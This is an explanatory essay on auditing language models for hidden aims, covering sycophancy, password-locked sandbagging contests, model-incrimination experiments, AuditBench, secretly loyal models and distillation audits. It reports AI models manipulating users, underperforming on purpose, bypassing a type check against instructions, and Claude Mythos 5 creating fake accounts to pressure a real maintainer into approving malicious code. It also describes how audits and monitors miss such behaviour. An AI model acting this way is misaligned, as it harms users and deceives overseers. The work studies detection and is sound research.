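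Continued use also influenced which model OpenAI released. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company tested several candidate versions on a sample of users. According to four employees, users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Choosing between finished versions is a kind of optimization, so the released model was partly optimized for return visits even if no reward in training depended on them.

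The flattery was visible in the outputs within days. In one exchange that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" as a business, and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential, which is hard to see as a reasonable response to evidence. But the cause was not visible in the outputs, and some observers got it wrong even with other evidence. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the system prompt from before and after OpenAI's first fix, and pointed to a line in the old one, "Try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI later confirmed that this line was not the cause. The mistake was understandable because changing the prompt did reduce the flattery, but a prompt can suppress a behaviour that it didn't create.

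The outputs also could not have shown whether approval or continued use mattered more. The objectors inside OpenAI complained that HH validated users with over-the-top language and that it was too eager to keep the conversation going. Approval and continued use also tend to rise together, because people return to a chatbot they like. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that perhaps 100,000 people still used it every day, and that users were protesting partly because its replacement seemed cold.

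OpenAI had far more outputs than any outsider and still missed the problem before release. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

### When the signal is certain

Williams and colleagues designed the reward themselves, so we know it was ratings from simulated users. One of their settings shows how misleading the outputs can be. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience in the simulation and tended to give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences and push users toward the harmful choice.

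The model encouraged smoking in those conversations to get a better rating, but someone reading them would probably conclude that somebody wanted the user to smoke. The answers wouldn't look like sycophancy, because the users had stated no view for the model to agree with. A reader who compared topics might work out the real aim, because the model also learned to encourage theft, and it is hard to think of a sponsor who would profit from both.

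The therapy-like setting, in which the model learned to single out susceptible users, gives a cleaner test. The researchers showed one trained model two requests that differed only in how they described the user's character. The model responded harmfully to the user who seemed easily led and appropriately to the independent one. Being easily led is no evidence that a harmful plan is a good idea, so reasonable updating can't explain the difference. The comparison also suggests that the model's behaviour depends on how the user will react.

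But an investigator has to think of varying that trait. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish the trained model from the original in the version with 2% susceptible users.

Asking the model for its reasons would have been misleading. Williams and colleagues let a model trained with 10% susceptible users write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes included open plans to manipulate users for their own benefit. It very rarely included a harmful motive. Anyone who took these explanations at face value would conclude from most of them that the model was trying to be kind but was misguided.

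Screening outputs during training could make it harder to see what they were optimized to achieve. After another language model removed harmful conversations from the booking assistant's training data, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

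## Telling a deliberate act from inability or confusion

A sycophantic answer at least leans toward an opinion the user has stated, but a sandbagged answer looks like an ordinary bad one. It is meant to make an evaluator falsely believe that the model lacks some ability. Suppose an evaluator asks the assistant to compare funds A and B, and the comparison is full of errors. The model might not understand funds, or it might understand them well and be hiding it. If both kinds of model would fail equally often, the evaluator can't tell from the errors which kind made them.

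### Five models, two of them hiding an ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., December 2025) describes a contest that tested whether investigators can tell these cases apart. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models.

One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password didn't help with the questions, so a higher score with it proved that the model already had the ability. The rules required a gap of at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The other three models were benign and had to score within five points of the models they came from. A second team of three or four people then had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the first team had trained any of the five.

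In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried prompts that might elicit better answers, and used probes, which are small classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three benign models as sandbaggers, partly because harmless transcripts often looked suspicious to people searching for sandbagging. The probes flagged a sandbagger on many tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them.

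In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they got two of the five right, the same score a team would have had by accusing every model.

The most useful method in the second phase was training a model on correct answers written by a stronger one. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. One example can hardly teach a model a whole subject, so a large jump suggests that the model already had the ability. But some benign models improved as well. A model may fail to show an ability for ordinary reasons, such as misreading what kind of answer the test requires, and one example could fix that too.

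How strongly an improvement suggests sandbagging therefore depends on how often benign models also improve. Suppose that one model in ten is a sandbagger and that sandbaggers always improve. If benign models improved 5% of the time, an improvement would raise the probability of sandbagging from 10% to 69%. If they improved half the time, the probability would rise only to 18%. These rates are invented. Taylor and colleagues had ten models, including five from an easier practice round, which is too few to estimate the real rates.

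None of this matters much to an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do, because the training reveals the ability whether or not the model was concealing it. Taylor and colleagues recommend the training for that purpose, but it required correct answers to the test in question, since training on other tests didn't work. They also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for its own reasons.

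The contest is weaker evidence about aims. The first team wanted the investigators to underrate the two sandbaggers, so in that sense the wrong answers had a purpose. But the models had only learned to do badly when the password was missing, which they could do without representing an evaluator.

A model can underperform on purpose without trying to fool anyone. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which DeepSeek R1 read documents about what would happen to it if it scored too well. It often took these documents as an instruction to underperform, and this was apparently why it withheld its ability. Measuring that ability could not have revealed the reason.

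### Investigating why a model did something

Researchers call the investigation of such cases *model incrimination* or *model forensics*. The essay calls a bad action *misalignment* if the system took it knowing that it violated the user's intent, and a *mistake* if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. The difference affects what a company should do next. If a confused model deletes the code that monitors it, a filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval may be enough, but a model that deleted the code deliberately would look for a way around the filter.

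*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, introduces six practice environments and uses a simple procedure to investigate a model's motives. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and use it only to form hypotheses, because it doesn't always reflect why the model acted. They then change something in the environment that should affect the model's behavior under one hypothesis but not another, and run the model again. Because nobody knows the true motive, the paper's standard of proof is agreement between independent experiments.

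In one environment that Aditya and Gerson examined in detail, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company. Among the company's files, it found a legal review showing that the main client was a government agency in Myanmar using the product for mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. Its instructions were to make the pitch as compelling as possible, but in 65% of runs it added a warning to the email.

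The AI's reasoning suggested several motives, including moral objections, fear of breaking the law, and a wish to protect the investors or the company. Aditya and Gerson tested these motives by changing the files and the email's recipient.

| Version of the task | Runs in which Kimi K2.5 gave a warning |
|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
| Legal review contains only mundane matters | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
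| Several suspected motives removed together | about 3% |
| Email goes to the company's board | 88% |
| Email goes to a reporter | 29% |
| Email goes to a regulator | 23% |
| Email goes to landlords | 11% |

Removing the ethical content had about three times as much effect as removing any other single factor. But if the model had added the warning only because of the surveillance, it should have warned the regulator about as often as the board. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake in the company also matters. If they're right, the model added the warning partly to make people with money at risk understand what they were paying for.

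Asking the model would have led to a different conclusion. Kimi K2.5's justifications for its edits included many motives at once, and ethics was not the most common.

Aditya and Gerson point out a weakness in the experiments, which is that it's hard to know exactly what each change altered. Removing the passages about human rights probably also makes the legal risk look smaller, so concern about legal risk might explain some of the drop from 65% to 35%. One motive can also mask the effect of another. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference in the original task, but it lowered the rate once several stronger motives were gone. An investigator who tested one factor at a time would have wrongly concluded that the country didn't matter.

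### Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcuts

The researchers could only partly explain a case involving a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model was asked to add an automatic check for type errors (a common kind of programming mistake) to a software library and save the change. The library already contained many such errors, and the check blocked the save until somebody fixed them. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. It remarked in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

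The researchers first asked whether the model was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding effort, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix, and its rate of workarounds did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If it sincerely thought the errors should stay, it should sometimes advise leaving them when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. Together, these results are good evidence of something like laziness.

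They then asked whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove. A model that knew might try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose between showing a reviewer enough of its work to expose the workaround and showing a narrower part that wouldn't. Kimi K2 Thinking didn't choose the narrower option more often after cheating than after doing the job properly.

This is evidence that the model didn't know it was doing wrong only to the extent that a model that did know would have hidden what it did, and nobody has measured how often one would. The model may have suspected a test or found the choice of reviews confusing. It may also have been willing to take a shortcut but unwilling to hide it, as many people are. The researchers found no substantial evidence of misalignment but say they could easily be wrong.

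Another of the essay's conclusions about the same model seems less well supported. Kimi K2 Thinking often copied in answers to the practice questions when it had to write instructions to help a weaker model solve maths problems. It stopped when the software made it write down, after each turn, whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement. But a model that was cheating knowingly might also stop if it had to report on itself every turn, so the result fits both explanations.

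### Why Mythos 5 put pressure on a real person

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The attempt failed, and the institute has found no evidence of resulting harm.

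Mythos 5 clearly meant the fake accounts to make the maintainer approve the code, so that it could get to the data. The transcript did not show whether the model understood that it was manipulating a real person. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute's researchers were still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

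To test whether Mythos 5 had simply mistaken the maintainer for a character, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work so far. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. If the model had been confused, enough of this information should have stopped it.

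With about four of the additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked, that continuing was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it carried on with the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it carried on in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers find even that rate concerning, but the drop suggests that a direct instruction influenced the model much more than facts about who would get hurt.

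Other models besides Mythos 5 did this too. Six of the seven models compared often continued in situations where, when asked, they answered that a real person would suffer. This gap between the models' answers and their behavior depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in three models, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant. Many human developers use such assistants, so the file is roughly as likely in a real project as in a staged one and should barely change the odds. Mythos 5 also made the circular argument that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise must be solvable and no other route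 was open.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested, including less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

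A strong expectation could explain part of the pattern without any such motive. Hacking exercises usually take place in simulations, and a model that has seen many of them might interpret everything as part of one. But a fixed expectation wouldn't explain why Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it went further into the task, even though the evidence didn't support this.

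*Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had investigated similar behaviour in September, after a configuration error connected its models to the internet during other hacking exercises. In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 published malicious software while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence from that run, without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, which is a reason to distrust its other answers. The model stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous.

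Another model in the same investigation behaved more as if it had made a mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that it had permission because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. It was still reckless, since it almost never checked this assumption, but it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

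In July, Anthropic said that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs. An automated monitor that looked for sabotage and recklessness in models' reasoning would have made the same error and missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the reasoning as evidence that nothing real was at stake.

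What in training caused this behaviour is unsettled. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training process. Anthropic, which did have access, found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning in some training runs, but the rate didn't rise as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of Järviniemi and colleagues' hypothesis.

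It's equally unclear why newer models do better. In the institute's test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains such improvements. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test might not behave well elsewhere.

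These findings make plain confusion an unlikely explanation for the fake accounts, but they don't reveal a hidden aim. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the incidents it assessed in September. There may be no clear answer to whether Mythos 5 "knew" it was doing wrong, as the essay's definition of misalignment requires. It could state the relevant facts when asked, but it often attacked without ever raising them. The essay allows that a model may be "split-brained", with one mechanism driving an action while another represents disapproval of it.

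### The objection that researchers read too much into behaviour

Terms such as "motivated reasoning" and "laziness" come from descriptions of people. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of human-like failures in AI claim more than their evidence supports. The same suspicious behaviour, they write, could come from an ambiguous instruction, role-playing, a habit that training rewarded, such as finishing the task, or a genuine internal goal. Many experiments lack the controls needed to tell these causes apart.

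In one of their examples, models disabled a mechanism for shutting them down while they were solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. A follow-up investigation found that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, and the behaviour disappeared when the instructions made the priority clear.

Misalignment is also hard to measure. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model outputs with different language-model judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A study that reports a 6% rate after training on harmful data might therefore have found very little.

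Some of this applies to the work on Mythos 5, in which Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, one of the models under investigation, to classify every run. If judges disagree as much as Gupta and colleagues found, small differences between models in the institute's tests may mean nothing. For example, Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The main result is much less fragile, because no plausible change of judge would turn an attack in every run into an attack in almost none. Gupta and colleagues also list "finish the task" as an alternative to a genuine goal, yet the institute thinks something close to that was driving the model.

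Defenders of model forensics can accept most of the objection. Gupta and colleagues accept human-like descriptions as long as the evidence supports them. The essay on warning shots starts from the same concern and lists ten cases, including the shutdown case, in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. Changing one feature of a situation and rerunning the model is also the kind of control that Gupta and colleagues find missing elsewhere.

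The essay defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. On this definition, "Kimi K2 Thinking is lazy" means that the model takes more shortcuts when the work is harder, whether or not it feels reluctant. Further experiments could disprove this claim.

This reply works well for claims about what a model will do in situations like those already tested. It's weaker for predicting behaviour in a new kind of situation, where a trained habit and a represented goal could lead to different actions. The institute's experiments all involved hacking exercises, and its researchers make no claim about how far the results extend. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also still applies, because varying the context gives investigators more behaviour to explain, and several combinations of aims and errors may explain all of it.

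Investigators could at least check their methods on models whose reasons they already know, as auditors do with models trained to have a hidden objective. The essay proposes comparing two models that take the same bad action, one knowingly and one by mistake. A reliable method should classify only the first model's action as deliberate. The essay describes a rough version of this test in which an assistant had to repay a friend. One model had instructions to send the money to an address one letter different from the friend's. Another made the payment normally, and the researchers then edited its records so that the wrong address appeared everywhere, making the payment an honest error.

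## Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Auditors practise on *model organisms*, models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw so that they can check the auditor's answer. In an audit, the auditor chooses the questions and, if the developer cooperates, can also read the training data or examine the model's internal activity.

In a blind contest that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. According to Anthropic, those three succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that revealed it. The fourth team could only query the model. Greater access doesn't guarantee success, as the sandbagging contest showed, and one model is too few to tell which tools work in general.

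### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours and further training not to admit to it. Some of the behaviours have a target in the sense used here. One model steers conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached to it, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others are habits, such as getting peppier as a conversation goes on.

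The investigating agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeds if a language-model judge finds that any of the ten is right. The team tried 13 tool settings, which were ordinary chat alone and chat plus one of twelve tools, and ran each setting 16 times on every model. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
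|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | The model continues plain text outside any chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | The model continues an answer that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | The agent writes its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads about conversations that Petri, another automated auditor, has held | 30.9% |
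| Honesty steering | The auditor alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts and runs them all. Without it, the same three tools were no better than plain chat.

Five of the tools read or alter the model's internals, and their effect varied across the four groups of models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, made little difference in another, and lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points in the remaining two. The groups are the same size, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. The best of these tools reached 44% in a comparison in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

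Allowing ten guesses is generous. The benchmark also includes only models with hidden objectives, so its success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

### How the behaviour got in

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into some models with fictional documents that described it, and into others with sample chats that displayed it. They then trained both kinds of model not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method, which made the four groups.

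The tools' average success rate was 51.3% for document-trained models with the milder secrecy training but 22.2% for chat-trained models with the tougher kind. On the latter models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

The overall success rate of 58.0% combines similarly uneven results. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two document-trained groups, so to average 58.0% it must have succeeded in only about 31% of audits of chat-trained models. This makes sense because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will tend to write more of them when it continues plain text. An assistant that a company had tuned on sample sales chats would probably resemble the chat-trained models, which are harder to audit this way.

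The two kinds of model also differ in how often they describe their own behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any secrecy training, document-trained models did so in about 51% of answers to test questions and chat-trained models in about 9%. A model can evidently learn to do something without learning to describe it, and an auditor will find out little by questioning such a model.

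### Evidence that led nowhere

Tools often produced good evidence that the agent then failed to use. Sometimes the agent never tried the tool, as happened in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper.

Other tools misled the agent. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have.

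In the remaining cases, the agent saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model hardcoded answers to impossible programming problems, writing code that passed the listed tests without solving anything. A tool that reads internals detected activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was very close to the actual behavior, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. For another model, Petri's summaries explicitly described the escalating enthusiasm, but the agent called it sycophancy.

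Checking a guess is much easier than coming up with it. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely discovered this through plain chat, since it had no reason to claim to work there. User sampling, which makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent tried out that identity, saw the difference, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

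A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably use more of the evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Tools for reading a model's internals have also improved. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) studies a method that describes a model's internal activity in sentences. Bazzani and Mossing report that it revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned one. An auditor might not think of that hypothesis unaided. But the sentences often contain false claims. In a test on a small model, Bazzani and Mossing used the sentences to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and more training and better designs hardly improved the results. They suspect that the internal activity holds little information about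 what the model would have done without the hint.

Even a correct list of behaviours can leave out the aim behind them. Shenoy and colleagues trained an add-on that makes models describe what they have learned. It achieved a 59% success rate on AuditBench, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. They also applied it to a model that had learned 52 odd habits in order to score well with reward models. Across 100 questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of these habits but never the aim of getting high scores.

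### Loyal to one politician

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Lamerton and Roger built such models in three sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The model encourages a user to act, even violently, if the user already holds extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. It did so in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of those that did not, and at most 1% of those that involved a different politician.

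They then audited the models with five levels of background knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detections by fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | They can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's identity | 0–17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | Not a real audit, since nothing is left to find |

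The fixed prompts covered five techniques, including direct questions and the three that AuditBench also used. The auditors tried each technique 30 times per model at each level. At levels 1 to 3, they detected nothing in 450 attempts on each model. At level 4, they found something in 21 of 450 attempts across the three main models, or about 5%. Petri, which adapts its questions as it goes, also did not trigger the behaviour at levels 1 to 3.

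The zeros at level 3 are the most surprising, because those auditors knew what kind of user to imitate. But the behaviour appears only when that user supports the right politician. An auditor who plays an extremist supporter of anyone else gets a refusal, as they would from an honest model. So a wrong guess gives the auditor no hint about the right politician, and it makes the model look honest.

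In principle, the auditor could test every possible principal under every possible condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 conversations for each pairing. With a hypothetical 200 principals and 50 conditions, that would be 200,000 conversations, and the auditor could find the true pairing only if it was on the list. Comparing likelihoods under suspected aims, as Amram did, also requires a list of those aims.

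An auditor with the right hypothesis still needs a control, such as rerunning the same prompts with another politician's name. At level 5, Petri's conversations triggered the behaviour in 40% to 50% of runs on the three models. But they also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of runs on the smallest model before it had any loyalty, presumably because a sufficiently leading conversation can push a weak model into almost anything. On the middle-sized model, fixed prompts produced loyal-looking answers 18% of the time when they named the true principal, and 4% to 8% of the time when they named one of four other politicians.

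Reading the training data was more productive. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations into ordinary ones, drew 100 at random, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the top rating were planted, compared with three of five at one in 16 and one of three at one in 32. These counts are tiny, but a single planted conversation could give an auditor the politician's name, which the other methods lacked.

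There are two reasons not to expect this everywhere. These conversations encouraged political violence, which is easier to notice than a mild preference for fund A. And subliminal learning can pass on a preference through data in which a reader can't see any sign of it.

### Getting by with a vaguer hypothesis

Some newer methods let the auditor specify less of the hypothesis in advance. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require knowing the condition that activates a suspected behaviour. The auditor trains the suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour but lets only a small part of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour, hidden behind some condition, picks it up more readily than one that doesn't.

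For example, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run, although ordinary test prompts don't reveal this. When Kane and colleagues trained the model but let only 5% of its parameters change, it learned to make such claims 64% as much as it did with unrestricted training. Under the same limit, it learned nothing from examples of lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had never caught it doing. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from an unmodified model, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. An auditor of the fund assistant could therefore test for covert selling without knowing which customers receive it, but would still have to suspect it first. Kane and colleagues have not yet tried the method in a realistic audit.

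Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, describe an audit that doesn't require knowing the topic of the hidden preference. They gave a small model a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta, which showed when someone asked about drinks and almost never otherwise. The auditor, who has both this model and the original it came from, attaches a small add-on to the original and trains the add-on to imitate the altered model's word probabilities on unrelated requests. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it should keep the most consistent one and drop the scattered changes that had been masking it. If that difference is the preference for Fanta, the original with the add-on will start bringing up Fanta unprompted.

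Petri identified the preference for Fanta in 33% of sessions with the suspect model and in all sessions with the imitation. The rate for AuditBench's agent rose from 17% to 67%. For a hidden preference for owls, the improvement was smaller, from 37% to 70% with Petri and from 13% to 30% with the agent. Talaei and colleagues had told Petri to look for preferences without saying which one, so this test is comparable to Lamerton and Roger's level 2. Part of the success may also come from the add-on matching the way they planted the preference. Other kinds of add-on learned to favour Fanta when asked about drinks, but Petri found the preference in fewer than half of the sessions with them.

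### Questioning a student instead

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, also make an imitation, but for a different reason. They worry about a model that is capable enough to recognise an audit and behave well during it. If a second model learned the first one's aims but not its skill at hiding them, auditors could question the second model instead. The procedure has three steps:

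1. Collect the suspect's replies to ordinary chat requests.
2. Train another model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that the suspect gave to possible next words in those replies.
3. Ask the student questions such as what makes it different from other AI assistants, and count the answers that describe the hidden behaviour.

The suspects were the 14 document-trained AuditBench models with the milder secrecy training, and each student was a copy of the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B from which the suspects derive. With a neutral system prompt, the suspects confessed in about 4% of answers and the students in 16%. The rates were 7% and 40% with a prompt that encouraged honesty, and 22% and 65% with the prompt that pressed hardest for disclosure.

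Language models make false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective. Prasanna and colleagues checked for false confessions by training a student on a model with no hidden behaviours. Under the most forceful prompt, the student falsely confessed in at most 1.5% of answers for 12 of the 14 behaviours. For the other two, self-promotion and seeking emotional attachment, the rate was 16.5%, compared with 97% and 100% for the students of models that had those behaviours.

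The researchers tested each student many times during training and reported its highest rate, but tested each suspect only once, which favours the students. The same check addresses this problem, because the student of the harmless model had the same advantage and still rarely confessed.

The confessions also helped an auditor who didn't know what to look for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read three randomly chosen answers and tried to name the hidden behaviour without a list of options. It got at least the topic right 78% of the time for students and 38% for suspects.

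The student doesn't seem to learn about the hidden behaviour from examples of it. When the researchers removed every reply that displayed the behaviour from the training data, confession rates hardly changed. Students of the model that grows peppier over a conversation were trained only on single replies, which can't show that change, yet they confessed more than 80% of the time under the most insistent prompt.

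The method is limited so far. A smaller student, Llama 8B, confessed in 18% of answers, less often than the suspects did. This is probably because it doesn't share their starting weights, so an outsider without the original model might learn nothing. A developer could use an earlier version of its own model as the student, as Prasanna and colleagues now recommend.

The method also worked much less well on models with the tougher secrecy training, raising confessions only from 0.3% to 7%. These models may be better at hiding the behaviour, or they may no longer represent it in a way they can report. Prasanna and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. When they translated the models' internal activity into sentences, the behaviour was named 5% to 6% of the time, compared with 32% to 41% for models with the milder training. None of the audited models plans how to evade an audit, so the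 worry that prompted the research remains untested.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users of a commercial chatbot found an undisclosed influence on its answers without any of these tools. They had asked Grok 4, then the newest model from Elon Musk's company xAI, for its opinion on controversial subjects. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the result by asking for a one-word answer to whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok answered "Israel". Users could not have traced the influence from that word alone, but Grok also displayed its reasoning and searches. It had searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the conflict, noting that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".

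The pattern varied by question and between runs. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango. In one run that Willison cites, Grok instead looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

Willison doubted that a hidden instruction to follow Musk explained the behavior, because Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides. He guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked to Musk when asked for its own opinion.

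xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. When asked what it thinks, the company wrote, the model reasons that as an AI it has no opinion, but because it knows that it comes from xAI, it searches for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". If that's right, the answers favoured a principal whom nobody had told the model to serve. The account fits the change that Willison saw when he reworded the question, but it comes from the company itself and doesn't explain how training produced the habit. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

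eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that when the news agency AFP asked Grok whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk's opinions, Grok denied it. Judging by the system prompt, the denial was accurate, but it would have wrongly reassured anyone looking for Musk's influence. Grok's searches revealed this influence because it had to look up what Musk thought. A model that had absorbed his opinions in training could have given the same one-word answer without searching.
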